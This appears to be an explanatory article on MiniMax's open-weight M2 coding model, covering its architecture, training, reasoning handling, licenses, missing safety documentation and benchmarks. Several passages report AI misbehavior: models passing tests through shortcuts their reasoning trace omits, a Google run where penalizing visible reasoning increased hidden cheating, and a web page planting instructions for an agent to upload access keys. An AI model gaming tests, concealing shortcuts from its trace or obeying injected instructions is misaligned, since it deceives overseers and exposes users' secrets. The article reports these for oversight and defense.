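# MiniMax-M2: the October 2025 open-weight coding model, its documentation and its outside tests

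## What MiniMax released in October 2025

MiniMax-M2 is a large language model for programming and for long tasks that involve software tools. The Shanghai company MiniMax released it on 27 October 2025 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it on their own hardware. MiniMax was founded in December 2021, according to *MiniMax M2 & Agent* by the developer Simon Willison (2025). The company also makes video, speech and music models. Its earlier language model MiniMax-M1 came out with open weights in June 2025, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

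M2 is meant mainly to serve as an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools such as a command line, a browser or a code runner. The model only produces text. A separate program, the scaffold, runs the tool calls, returns their results and manages the message history. Because the model processes that growing history at every step, agents use a large number of tokens (words or pieces of words). M2.1, the next model in the series, used an average of 3.72 million tokens per task on one bug-fixing benchmark, by MiniMax's count.

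That makes the price per token important. MiniMax's launch post listed M2's API, which lets other programs use the model on the company's servers, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At that rate, 3.72 million tokens would cost about $1.12 if all were input. MiniMax said its prices were 8% of those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that M2 was nearly twice as fast, at around 100 tokens per second. Use was free until 7 November 2025. MiniMax offered the API on its developer platform and published the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. It calls this open-sourcing, though the launch post offers weights and deployment guides, not training data or training code.

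MiniMax said it built the model because it needed one itself. Its staff were using agents to write code, sort user feedback and screen job applicants, and found no model that was good, cheap and fast at once. The company wrote that the best foreign models were expensive and rather slow, while Chinese ones cost less but lagged in performance and speed. Caixin's *MiniMax Unveils M2 Model to Compete on Speed and Cost* (2025) places the launch in a fierce price war among Chinese model makers.

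### The design

MiniMax describes the model in two documents. The first is the model card, a page published with a model that covers what it is, how it performs and how to use it. M2's card gives the model's size and benchmark scores but little about its internals. The second, the technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, describes the internals and was published in May 2026, seven months after the release. It also covers the later models M2.5 and M2.7, and none of its nine sections is about safety.

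M2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, or experts. The model turns each token into a list of 3,072 numbers and sends the list through 62 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens. A small routing function then scores 256 experts, and the layer sends the token through the 8 that score highest. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each of the 200,064 tokens in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution.

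The network has 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion, or about 4.3%, are active, meaning that they process any single token. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts, or 3.1%. The share of active parameters is higher because every token also passes through the attention steps and other shared parts. If all the shared parts count as active, the experts hold roughly 227 billion of the 230 billion parameters.

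Using only a small share of the parameters for each token reduces computation but not the memory needed for the weights. Computation per token grows roughly with the number of active parameters, so M2 needs about as much as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. But the next token may need different experts, so all 256 in every layer must be available. The weights take up about 230 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and about 460 at two, not counting memory for the conversation.

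The model card also attributes "smaller per-request memory" to the 10 billion active parameters, but the two seem to be separate. The memory each request adds is mostly its attention cache, the stored data on earlier tokens, and the size of that cache depends on the attention design. M2 does save memory there, because its 48 attention heads share 8 sets of stored keys and values, which cuts the cache to a sixth of what 48 separate sets would need.

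MiniMax tested its choice of many small experts on a much smaller model with 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, trained on 500 billion tokens. One version used 2 of 32 experts per token and the other 8 of 128, so the active share was the same. The version with 128 smaller experts scored 24.1 against 19.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 32.5 against 29.7 on the programming test HumanEval. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the two differed by only 0.4 points. The gain looks real for mathematics and code at that scale, but MiniMax gives no such comparison at M2's full size.

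MiniMax-M2 also has three small add-on modules that predict the next few tokens. The main model checks these predictions in a single pass, which is faster than generating the tokens one by one. MiniMax reports that output quality stays identical because the main model still verifies every token.

### The return to full attention

M2 uses full attention in all its layers, which means the model compares each token with every token before it. The computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length, a serious drawback for agents with long histories. To reduce it, MiniMax's January 2025 model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined full attention with a kind whose computation grows more slowly. The combination appeared to match full attention on standard benchmarks, but at larger scale it did worse on multi-step reasoning problems.

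For M2 the company tested another economy, sliding-window attention, in which some layers look back only over a fixed stretch of recent text. It continued the training of several such hybrids for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The losses showed up at length:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, short prompts) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER word test, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
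| RULER word test, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation into a language learned from a grammar book in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

Before supervised training, full attention and the hybrid performed the same on short prompts. After it, the results were more mixed. Full attention led by 54.7 to 50.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, while the hybrid won on some shorter agent tasks, including a simulated retail help desk (67.5 to 62.3).

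MiniMax also had practical reasons for not using more efficient kinds of attention. The software for them was less mature, and it was unclear how well they would work with the token-guessing modules. Some lacked built-in support for reusing the stored data of a repeated prompt, which agents do constantly.

MiniMax chose full attention based on the methods and tools of 2025, and has since reversed that choice. At the launch of M3 in June 2026, it called the quadratic growth in computation an "inherent flaw" of full attention and switched to a sparse method, which first selects the blocks of earlier text worth comparing. It reported that the new method matched full attention on most capabilities and cut the computation per token to a twentieth at a length of one million tokens.

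M2's context limit is 192K tokens. Google Cloud's *MiniMax M2* lists the exact figure as 196,608. MiniMax raised the limit in stages, from 8K through 32K to 192K.

### Training, and which model the report describes

MiniMax pre-trained the model on 29.2 trillion tokens, teaching it to predict the next token of existing text. The main phase used 19.9 trillion tokens, and a final phase that also lengthened the context used 9.3 trillion. The text came from web pages, books, academic papers and code, and MiniMax weighted code, mathematics and science above their natural share.

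MiniMax then ran supervised training on worked examples that alternate reasoning with tool calls and keep the earlier reasoning in the history. MiniMax calls this pattern interleaved thinking, and M2 works worse when a scaffold removes the earlier reasoning. MiniMax generated many candidate examples and kept those that passed its checks. For office and research tasks, the examples came from "strong teacher models", which the report does not name.

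The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. MiniMax favored tasks whose results a program can check. For bug fixing, it collected merged code changes from GitHub along with their tests, and built a runnable environment for each. A fix counted only if it passed the tests that had failed because of the bug and broke none that had passed before. For whole applications, which had no ready-made tests, a second agent opened the finished program, clicked through it and graded what happened.

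The report gives the reward at each step as a weighted sum:

r = α · r(process) + β · r(speed) + r(performance)

The process term penalizes faults during an attempt, such as malformed tool calls or mixed languages. The speed term falls as the attempt takes longer relative to a reference time, and the performance term reflects success at the task. To update the model, MiniMax compares the reward from each step onward with a baseline for the whole attempt, and raises the probability of the tokens in steps that beat the baseline. It caps each token's weight so that no single token shifts the model too far.

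The architecture and pre-training figures are explicitly for M2, but it is hard to tell how much of the later training applies to the October 2025 model. MiniMax writes that the components of those later stages evolved together from M2 to M2.7, and mostly does not date them. Its February 2026 announcement of M2.5 gives some clues to the dates. In it, MiniMax lists the process reward, the speed reward and its training system, Forge, among the work behind M2.5, and describes the capped update rule as one it had proposed a year earlier. It seems safe to say that the October model had supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, but the exact reward is uncertain. The chapter on "self-evolution", in which a model debugs its own training runs, is about M2.7.

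The same blurring affects the scores. The report's main results are for M2.7 and M2.5, and the original M2 appears only in a chart of eleven benchmarks. The largest gain in that chart is 33.8 points on the web-research test BrowseComp, from M2's 44.0, taken from its model card, to M2.7's 77.8. But M2.7 ran with a scaffold that clears old messages when the context fills up. MiniMax's model card for M2.1 lists a score of 56.9 for M2 with a similar aid, so the like-for-like gain is probably nearer 21 points.

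### Successors and present use

MiniMax has replaced M2 several times. The dates below come from the release list in MiniMax's *Models*. The scores are the percentage of SWE-bench Verified bugs each model fixed, as MiniMax measured them. The M3 score comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which took it from MiniMax's table.

| Release | Model | Headline score | With the Droid scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
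| 27 October 2025 | M2 | 69.4 | 68.1 |
| 22 December 2025 | M2.1 | 74.0 | 71.3 |
| February 2026 | M2.5 | 80.2 | 79.7 |
| 18 March 2026 | M2.7 | – | – |
| 1 June 2026 | M3 | 80.5 | – |

The Droid column is the fairer comparison for the first three models because their headline scores came from different scaffolds. M2 used one based on the open-source OpenHands, while M2.1 and M2.5 used Anthropic's Claude Code. For M2.7, the technical report gives a score on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it reached 56.2, compared with 55.4 for M2.5. M3 scored 59.0 on the same benchmark.

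M3 is also a larger model, with about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. MiniMax released M3.1 Flash on 19 October 2026 and its weights four days later, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). The newest model, M4, launched on 3 December 2026. MiniMax says it has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active, and uses sparse attention in every layer. Its weights are due some weeks after the launch, according to *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) from the Chinese technology site ifanr.

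M2 is still in use, though hosting companies have begun to drop the series. In late October 2026 the API overview in MiniMax's *Models* still offered it, under "Legacy Models". Google Cloud, which has sold access since 4 November 2025, still listed it in July 2026. But NVIDIA's *minimax-m2* page gave 26 February 2026 as the end of support for its hosted version, and CloudBase's *Deprecated Models List* gives 18 November as the date for moving its users from M2.7 to M3. Hugging Face counted 131,881 downloads of M2 in the month before late August 2026, while M2.1's page showed a monthly figure of 28,647. Downloads are a rough measure of use because one automated system can fetch the same files many times. Anyone who already has the weights can keep running M2 even if every host withdraws it.

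## Running the model with its earlier reasoning kept

M2 writes out its reasoning before a tool call, and it works best when the scaffold sends that reasoning back with every later request. A week after the release, MiniMax reported that users' software often left the reasoning out. *Interleaved Thinking Unlocks Reliable MiniMax-M2 Agentic Capability* (MiniMax, 2025), a post of 3 November, explained how to send it back and gave scores for M2 with and without it.

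### What the model sees at each step

In *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax writes a task done with interleaved thinking as a sequence:

(r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …)

Here r is a stretch of reasoning, a is an action such as a tool call, and o is the observation (the tool's output). The model writes each new r with everything before it in its context.

MiniMax contrasts this with two other designs. In the first, the model does all its reasoning before the first action, so it cannot revise the plan when a tool returns something unexpected. In the second, the model reasons before every action, but the scaffold deletes the reasoning afterwards. At step three, the model's input contains the earlier actions and observations (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂) but not the earlier reasoning (r₁, r₂).

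Suppose an agent has to repair a failing invoice test in three steps. This is the message history when the model begins the third:

| Entry | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix the failing invoice test | Fix the failing invoice test |
| Reasoning 1 | Rounding is the likely cause. Check the size of the error and what else uses the rounding function. | – |
| Action 1 | Run the test and search for the function | Run the test and search for the function |
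| Result 1 | Expected 10.01, got 10.02. Invoices and refunds both use the function. | Expected 10.01, got 10.02. Invoices and refunds both use the function. |
| Reasoning 2 | Changing the function could break refunds. Leave it alone and round only the invoice total. | – |
| Action 2 | Edit the invoice code and run all tests | Edit the invoice code and run all tests |
| Result 2 | The invoice test passes, but a tax test fails | The invoice test passes, but a tax test fails |

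Both histories contain the facts, but only the first contains the decision to leave the shared function alone. Without that decision, the model has to work out the risk to refunds again. If it doesn't, it may try to fix the tax test by changing that function.

### How to send the reasoning back

The same rule applies however M2 is hosted: add the model's complete reply to the history, unchanged, before adding the tool's result.

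When M2 runs locally, its reply is text with the reasoning inside think tags. MiniMax tells users in its model card to send that text back to the model in its original format. A scaffold that hides the reasoning from its users should therefore remove it only from the copy they see. The chat template, which turns the list of messages into one prompt, can also drop text. The surest check is to print the finished prompt for the third or fourth request and look for the earlier reasoning.

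MiniMax's own servers accept requests in two formats. In the OpenAI-compatible API, if the developer sets `reasoning_split` to true, the reasoning arrives in a separate field called `reasoning_details`. The developer then sends the whole message back with the next request, including that field and the tool calls. If the setting is false, the reasoning stays inside the `content` field between think tags, and the developer must leave that field untouched. These instructions come from a Chinese-language guide that MiniMax wrote for M2.1. In the October 2026 version of the guide, written for M3.1-Flash, MiniMax calls the separate reasoning field `reasoning_content`, so anyone still running M2 should check which field comes back.

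In the Anthropic-compatible API, the reply is a list of thinking, text and tool-use blocks. The developer adds the whole list to the history, followed by a message with the tool's result and the ID of the call that produced it. Code that keeps only the text and tool-use blocks loses the reasoning.

MiniMax traced most of the failures to OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions format, which has no standard way to send reasoning back to the model. Anthropic's format has one, but many applications still left out the earlier thinking. Model providers also give developers conflicting instructions. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared four providers and found that OpenAI recommends carrying the reasoning forward while DeepSeek advises discarding it. A scaffold that follows DeepSeek's advice will wrongly discard M2's earlier reasoning.

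Leaving out the model's earlier reasoning is an easy mistake to miss because the model still answers. The hosting company PPIO, whose guide to interleaved thinking uses M2 as its example, lists wrong tool calls, repeated calls and lost context among the possible results. MiniMax also lists weaker planning and self-correction. If an agent reruns a command whose output it already has, or returns to a plan it had rejected, the message history is the first thing to check.

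### MiniMax's five comparisons

To measure the effect, MiniMax removed the reasoning of all earlier turns before each call to the model. It published these scores in the November post:

| Benchmark | Kept | Dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| Tau^2 (simulated customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
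| GAIA (questions that need tools) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench (web research) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

The label on the Tau^2 row needs correcting. The row shows the largest of the five differences, but it seems to cover only the Telecom subset of τ²-Bench, where the model handles support for a simulated phone company. The model card gives M2 a score of 87 on that subset and 77.2 on the whole benchmark. The other four "kept" scores match the card's figures for the same benchmarks.

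The smaller differences could partly be chance. MiniMax used 103 GAIA questions, so the 7.8-point difference is about eight questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bugs, so the 2.2-point difference is 11 bugs. MiniMax gives neither error margins nor the number of runs for these comparisons. The Tau^2 and BrowseComp differences look too large to dismiss as chance.

MiniMax names software engineering among the tasks with "particularly large improvements" in the technical report, but it gives no figures there. The gain on software bugs is the smallest of the five gains in the November post.

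The scores are a good reason to keep the earlier reasoning when running M2, but they are much weaker evidence that interleaved thinking is the best way to build an agent. MiniMax trained M2 on examples that kept the earlier reasoning, so removing it in the tests put the model in a situation it had not been trained for. A model trained with its earlier reasoning deleted might learn to put its plans into files or visible replies, and might do just as well. Testing this would require training two models that differ only in whether that reasoning is kept, and MiniMax describes no such experiment. The five comparisons also don't show how M2's method compares with reasoning only at the start, because the model could reason before each action in both conditions.

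M2's higher BrowseComp score with old messages cleared suggests that deleting more of the history can help. In the later tests of M2.7, the scaffold dropped all earlier replies and tool results once the history passed 30% of the context limit, or about 59,000 tokens. This does not contradict the five comparisons, because a model can start afresh when everything is cleared, but when only the reasoning is deleted it still has a list of its actions without the reasons for them.

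### Evidence from other models

No outside group seems to have repeated MiniMax's comparison on M2. Tests on other models give very mixed results.

The widest test is by Li and colleagues, who ran eight models on tool-calling tasks of two to eight turns. They deleted the reasoning from earlier turns but kept it across the current turn's tool calls, so their deletion was milder than MiniMax's. The success rate of Baichuan-M2-32B, which is unrelated to MiniMax's model, fell from 51.8% to 0.5%, while R1-Distill-14B's rose from 0.9% to 4.9%. Five of the eight models changed by at most 3.1 points. Size did not predict the outcome, since the three models with 32 billion parameters ranged from almost no change to the 51.3-point drop.

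In one logged failure, R1-Distill-14B lost part of its reasoning and then issued the same directory listing 418 times in a single session. In another, Baichuan-M2 changed directory once and then stopped. Qwen3-8B still finished one task, but it needed 410 calls instead of 6, a difference that a final success score would not show.

Other results conflict, even for the same model. Li and colleagues found no clear effect for Qwen3-8B, but *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a gain of about 3–5% when that model keeps its reasoning, on the multi-turn part of the same benchmark. *DeepTool* (2026) reports higher scores with reasoning kept on all seven of its benchmarks. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), however, reports that keeping reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average results on three of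 four measures in conversation tasks.

One possible explanation is that reasoning matters most while its conclusions exist nowhere else. Wang, Luo and colleagues studied this with DeepSeek V4 Flash in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026). They divided each new stretch of reasoning into blocks and removed the 80% that were most predictable to a second model. Across 260 tasks, the average reward rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent used 25.5% fewer input tokens. In a separate test, deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score, but clearing the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code to disk did not.

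That would fit M2's scores. In bug fixing, the edited files and test results preserve much of the work, and M2 lost only 2.2 points. In web research, a half-tested hypothesis may exist only in the reasoning. This is a guess, however, because Wang and colleagues did not test M2.

### What keeping the reasoning costs

The earlier reasoning takes up context, and the user pays to send it again with each request. If M2 writes 800 tokens of reasoning per turn, the reasoning fills 24,000 tokens after 30 turns, about 12% of the model's context limit.

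The resending adds up faster. The first turn's reasoning goes out again with 29 later requests, the second turn's with 28, and so on:

800 × (29 + 28 + … + 1) = 800 × 435 = 348,000 tokens

Resending the model's earlier reasoning over a 30-turn task costs about $0.10 at the launch price of $0.30 per million input tokens. A 60-turn task resends roughly four times as much reasoning, 1.4 million tokens, which costs about $0.42. Both figures assume the host does not use caching, which lets a server reuse stored work on text it has already processed. Caching would lower both costs wherever the host charges less for repeated text.

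For most uses of M2, the extra cost of keeping its earlier reasoning is small given that deleting it could lose 12 points or more on research tasks. Deleting the reasoning may not save money if the model then makes extra calls to work out the same things again. On very long tasks, the space the reasoning takes up in the context is likely to matter more than the cost.

### What a readable trace is worth for oversight

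MiniMax also says the reasoning helps people because it makes failures "explainable and recoverable". In the invoice example, a developer who later found refunds broken could read the reasoning to see whether the model had considered them. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI encrypts its models' reasoning and Anthropic provides a readable summary, while anyone who runs M2 locally can log the full text.

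M2's reasoning text is more useful the better it reflects what drives the model's actions. M2 scores lower without its earlier reasoning, which suggests that it uses that reasoning but doesn't show that the reasoning is complete. For example, a model could write a fix that merely satisfies the test without saying so in its reasoning.

Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not feed into any production model. The frequency of words about cheating fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from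 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

In its technical report, MiniMax also describes training that acts on written reasoning, through rewards for "well-structured intermediate reasoning steps". As described, these rewards apply to the form of the reasoning, whereas Google's penalty applied to its content. A reward for clear structure gives a model no direct reason to hide a shortcut. It could give one indirectly if text that reads like careful work scores higher, because an open plan to cheat would then score lower. MiniMax does not explain how it judges structure, and it is uncertain whether the October 2025 model received this reward.

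MiniMax's report does not include figures on how often M2 takes shortcuts or how often its reasoning trace mentions them. Without those figures, a shortcut mentioned in the trace is a useful warning, but the lack of any mention is weak evidence that the work is sound. Developers still need to check the code changes and test results themselves.

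## Checking the license, the terms of use and the safety documentation

MiniMax changed the license label on M2's model card twice. The card first named Apache 2.0, a permissive license that allows commercial use. In an edit titled *update README*, MiniMax replaced it with the MIT license, which is shorter and equally permissive about commercial use, and added the warning to keep the model's earlier reasoning. In a later edit, *Update LICENSE*, it changed the label to "modified-mit" and linked it to a license file on GitHub.

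The Apache label seems not to have lasted long, because press coverage of the launch already gave the license as MIT. VentureBeat's *MiniMax-M2 is the new king of open source LLMs* said companies were free to deploy and retrain the model, even commercially. The "modified-mit" label was in place by 21 November 2025, 25 days after the release.

The license change upset at least one early supporter. In *YES!!*, a discussion on M2's Hugging Face page, the user CyborgPaloma first congratulated MiniMax on choosing the MIT license, but later complained that the company had changed it "after the fact without saying anything". CyborgPaloma objected less to the restriction than to MiniMax giving up what free-software advocates count as open source. The discussion shows no reply from MiniMax to the complaint.

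### The added condition

Companies have attached different conditions to licenses called "modified MIT", so a user cannot tell from the name what the modification is. The Chinese company Moonshot used such a license for its model Kimi K2 in July 2025. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*, quotes its condition that a product must display the name "Kimi K2" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. An early license file for MiniMax's M2.7, preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax MIT Variant 2025*, required every commercial product or service that used the software to display "MiniMax M2.7" prominently in its interface, regardless of its users or revenue.

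M2's condition is in the GitHub file, and MiniMax doesn't repeat it on the card or in the edit that introduced it. In a complaint, CyborgPaloma anticipates the reply that only millionaires lose out, which suggests a size threshold like Kimi K2's. That is too little to base a legal decision on, and the M2.7 wording is no substitute. The card links to the newest version of the file, so MiniMax could change the terms without changing the card. Anyone relying on the license should save a dated copy of the file with the weights.

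The changes probably make little difference to a hobbyist who runs M2 at home. The MIT text only requires people who pass on copies to include the copyright and permission notice. Both known "modified MIT" conditions apply to commercial products, so they wouldn't cover a private project.

A company that sells a product built on M2 has to read the condition before launch. Of the two known wordings, the early M2.7 file's would require a small company to display the model's name on screen, while Kimi K2's would require nothing. It is also unclear whether a product "uses" the model if the model only wrote some of its code. Displaying the name takes little effort, but a company that does not want to do so should get a written answer from MiniMax.

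Someone who downloaded the weights under the MIT label has a good case for continuing under those terms. The MIT license grants permission to anyone who obtains a copy and has no clause for withdrawing it. But lawyers disagree about whether a licensor can revoke a free license whose text, unlike Apache 2.0's, doesn't call it irrevocable. The downloader would also need proof of the date and the terms, such as a saved copy of the repository. This argument doesn't cover files downloaded after the license changed.

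Modified copies of M2 carry different license labels. ModelCloud labeled its converted version "MIT", while *MiniMax M2 REAP 162B A10B*, a smaller version that keeps 180 of the 256 experts per layer, is labeled "Modified MIT". A company using a modified copy should trace which version of M2 it came from, because the copy's label may be out of date or wrong.

### MiniMax's other licenses

MiniMax's license terms vary between models, and the table lists them for five. The entries for M1 and M3 come from the website systems-analysis.ru.

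| Model | License | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01, January 2025 | MiniMax's own | Allowed, but the largest companies need permission |
| MiniMax-M1, June 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
| M2, October 2025 | MIT, then modified MIT | Allowed under MIT; the modified version adds a condition |
| M2.7, March 2026 | Non-commercial | Needs written permission |
| M3, June 2026 | MiniMax Community License | Allowed with attribution and notice; products earning over $20 million a year need permission |

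The MiniMax-Text-01 license was much stricter than MIT. It prohibited military use, harm to minors and fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, among other things. It also prohibited using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users at the time of release needed permission. MiniMax could end the license if a user broke its terms.

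The MIT license has no list of prohibited uses, so by labeling the model MIT, MiniMax gave up its contractual grounds for objecting to military use, for example. Such a list is a weak safeguard for an open-weight model anyway. It gives a company grounds to act against a business it can identify, but it does not stop an anonymous user from running the weights offline.

MiniMax brought the restrictions back with M2.7. The *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, as listed in ScanCode LicenseDB, bans commercial use without prior written permission and lists five prohibited uses. Personal use, including coding on one's own hardware, is free. When users protested, MiniMax's Ryan Lee replied that staff had disagreed over whether to release the weights at all. Lee said MiniMax limited commercial use because some third-party hosts had compressed the model too far or swapped it without telling users,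 who then blamed MiniMax. Lee also conceded that "modified MIT" had been a poor name for the M2.7 license.

Several users answered that MiniMax could deal with bad hosts by enforcing its trademark, without restricting everyone else. That seems right for hosts that use the MiniMax name, and those are the hosts that damage its reputation. One user argued that a weekend bug fix written with M2.7 would make Linux unlawful, since companies use Linux commercially. This looks overstated, because the license defines commercial use as use "primarily intended" for commercial gain and expressly permits personal coding.

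The short license label is not enough for M2.5, which came between M2 and M2.7. The European Open Source AI Index, an outside audit of how open models are, lists its license as "Modified MIT". But ScanCode LicenseDB has a separate entry, *MiniMax Model License M2.5*, for a license dated 13 February 2026, and classes it as proprietary. Anyone moving from M2 to a later version has to check the terms again, and should look for separate files covering the code and the weights.

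### Hosted access has its own terms

The license on the weights does not cover a company's servers, so someone who calls M2 through an API also accepts the host's terms, which can limit uses that the weights' license allows. In NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2 Overview* (2025), for example, NVIDIA's trial terms applied to the service and its Open Model License to the model, with the MIT license listed as additional information. NVIDIA still listed the license as MIT when it posted the notice ending its support in February 2026, well after MiniMax had changed the license label.

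MiniMax's API also has terms of use separate from the license. The important questions for a business are which uses MiniMax prohibits, how long it stores prompts and replies, and whether it trains on them. A coding agent may send large parts of a private codebase to the server, along with any passwords in the files it reads. Running the model locally keeps that material in-house, as long as the agent's other tools don't send it elsewhere.

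*The MiniMax-M2 Series* says that MiniMax trained role-play behavior on feedback from "real product interactions". It does not name the products, and the passage does not show that MiniMax used API traffic. Customers should check the current terms or a written contract to find out whether MiniMax may train on data from their type of account.

### What the card and the technical report cover

The model card and the technical report are the two main places where a reader would look for safety information. This is what they contain:

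| Item | Model card | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Coding and agent work | The same, plus office work, conversation and role-play |
| Limitations | A warning to keep earlier reasoning | Some design trade-offs, but no list of unsuitable uses |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Nothing | Nothing |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Nothing | Nothing |
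| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Nothing | Nothing |
| Resistance to malicious instructions in tool results | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sources of training data | Nothing | Broad categories and a few named sources |

In the card, MiniMax gives 23 benchmark scores and a composite score, none of them for safety. The report's main results also cover 23 benchmarks and include no safety tests. Those benchmarks cover software engineering, application development, web research, office work, and reasoning and knowledge.

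MiniMax may have tested the model and kept the results private, or trained it to refuse harmful requests without describing how. The omission is more significant in the report than in the card, because launch cards are often short, while the report came seven months later and includes details as small as the order in which training collects finished attempts. Buyers have no results to check, so it is sensible to treat these risks as untested. Outside jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get past a model's refusals, are better evidence of what M2 refuses.

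The closest thing to safety training in the report is MiniMax's effort to reduce made-up answers. For web research, it accepted an example only if the answer rested on evidence the model had retrieved. For longer reports, a grader also scored how the model handled uncertainty and disclosed risks. MiniMax removed examples of office work that contained invented data or references. These steps should make the model more reliable, but an accurate model can still help someone do harm.

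The role-play training could discourage refusals. MiniMax penalizes replies that break character, and a model playing a harmful role may have to break character to refuse. A good grader could make an exception for this, but MiniMax doesn't say whether its grader does. It is also unclear whether the October 2025 model had this training.

For a model meant to run commands and browse the web, the most serious gap may concern malicious instructions in tool results. For example, an agent might look up an error message on a web page that contains hidden instructions to upload the user's access keys. The agent has to use the information on the page without obeying those instructions. MiniMax varied the scaffolds during training to help the model cope with different tool layouts, but that doesn't teach it which instructions to ignore, and neither does requiring answers to rest on retrieved evidence.

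Developers can reduce this risk without knowing how M2 would behave. They can run the agent in an isolated environment, keep passwords and keys out of it, and require a person to approve any action that sends data out. These measures limit the damage even if the model follows the hidden text.

The missing tests for dangerous capabilities matter more because MiniMax is working to improve the model's security skills. It writes that it is expanding CVE-Factory, a system that turns known software vulnerabilities into tasks for agents, towards "autonomous cybersecurity research". MiniMax presents this as defensive work, but finding flaws helps attackers too. The report does not measure how much the models could help in an attack. The expansion came after M2, so it is evidence of MiniMax's direction and not of what the October model can do.

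The phrase "safety guardrails" appears once in the report, in a list of features of the workspace where M2.7 helps with its own training. MiniMax does not explain what the guardrails do, but says M2.7 generated the entire workspace, with no human-written code. If the guardrails are part of that code, M2.7 wrote restrictions on its own work. What they prevent matters because MiniMax says this system does 30% to 50% of the team's daily work on new versions, with people reviewing the major decisions.

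NVIDIA did not fill these gaps when it hosted M2. It called the model ready for commercial use but told developers to check that it suited their industry and to address possible misuse. A listing in such a catalog is therefore not evidence of a safety review.

### What MiniMax discloses about training data

At launch, outsiders could learn almost nothing about the training data. *Open-Weights Coding Leader* listed the data and the specific training methods as undisclosed, and NVIDIA listed MiniMax's data collection method and the amount of text as "Undisclosed". The technical report later gave the amount of text and its broad types.

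The report gives more detail about the examples used after pre-training. The GitHub repositories behind the bug-fixing tasks had permissive licenses, and the command-line tasks began with the complete Stack Overflow dataset, a large collection of programming questions and answers. MiniMax names no datasets for the far larger pre-training collection, so an outside researcher could not reconstruct it or check whether a particular work is in it. MiniMax describes filtering that collection for quality but does not say how it handled personal data, copyrighted books or dangerous technical material.

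The limited disclosure also left outside auditors to guess at the base model. The European Open Source AI Index found no data sources or training code for M2.5, and listed its base model as "MiniMax-Text-01?", with a question mark. That guess is probably wrong, because MiniMax describes a separate pre-training run for the M2 series, with a different attention design.

MiniMax disclosed that it built its office-work training data around GDPval, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, and included some of the benchmark's own tasks. This casts doubt on the score it then reported for M2.7 on GDPval-AA, a version of the test by the evaluator Artificial Analysis that uses the same public set of tasks. M2.7 scored 50.0, up from 35.0 for M2.5. MiniMax does not say whether it kept the scored tasks out of training, so some of the gain may come from training on them. M2's original card has no GDPval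 score, so the problem does not affect the results MiniMax published at launch.

The unnamed "strong teacher models" that produced some of the examples are harder to assess. MiniMax used a changing group of them and, for slides, preferred teachers whose visual style it wanted its own model to learn. Training on another model's output, called distillation, is common, and the teachers could have been MiniMax's own models or open-weight models whose licenses allow it.

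If some of the teacher models belonged to other companies, those companies' terms on training with their output would matter. MiniMax itself prohibited this use of MiniMax-Text-01's output. The report has too little detail to show whether MiniMax broke anyone's terms, or whether the October 2025 model learned from the same teachers as the later models. A company that needs to know where its model's training data came from would have to ask MiniMax which teachers it used and when.

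## Weighing what outside testers found

M2's best-known outside result came on the day of its release. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) ranked it first among open-weight models on the Intelligence Index, the evaluation company's composite score from benchmarks it runs itself. M2 scored 61, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, against 69 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 63 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

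The index at that time matched the plain average of ten benchmarks. MiniMax lists all ten in M2's model card, where the other models' figures come from Artificial Analysis and M2's follow the same method:

| Test | M2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 78 | 88 | 88 | 94 |
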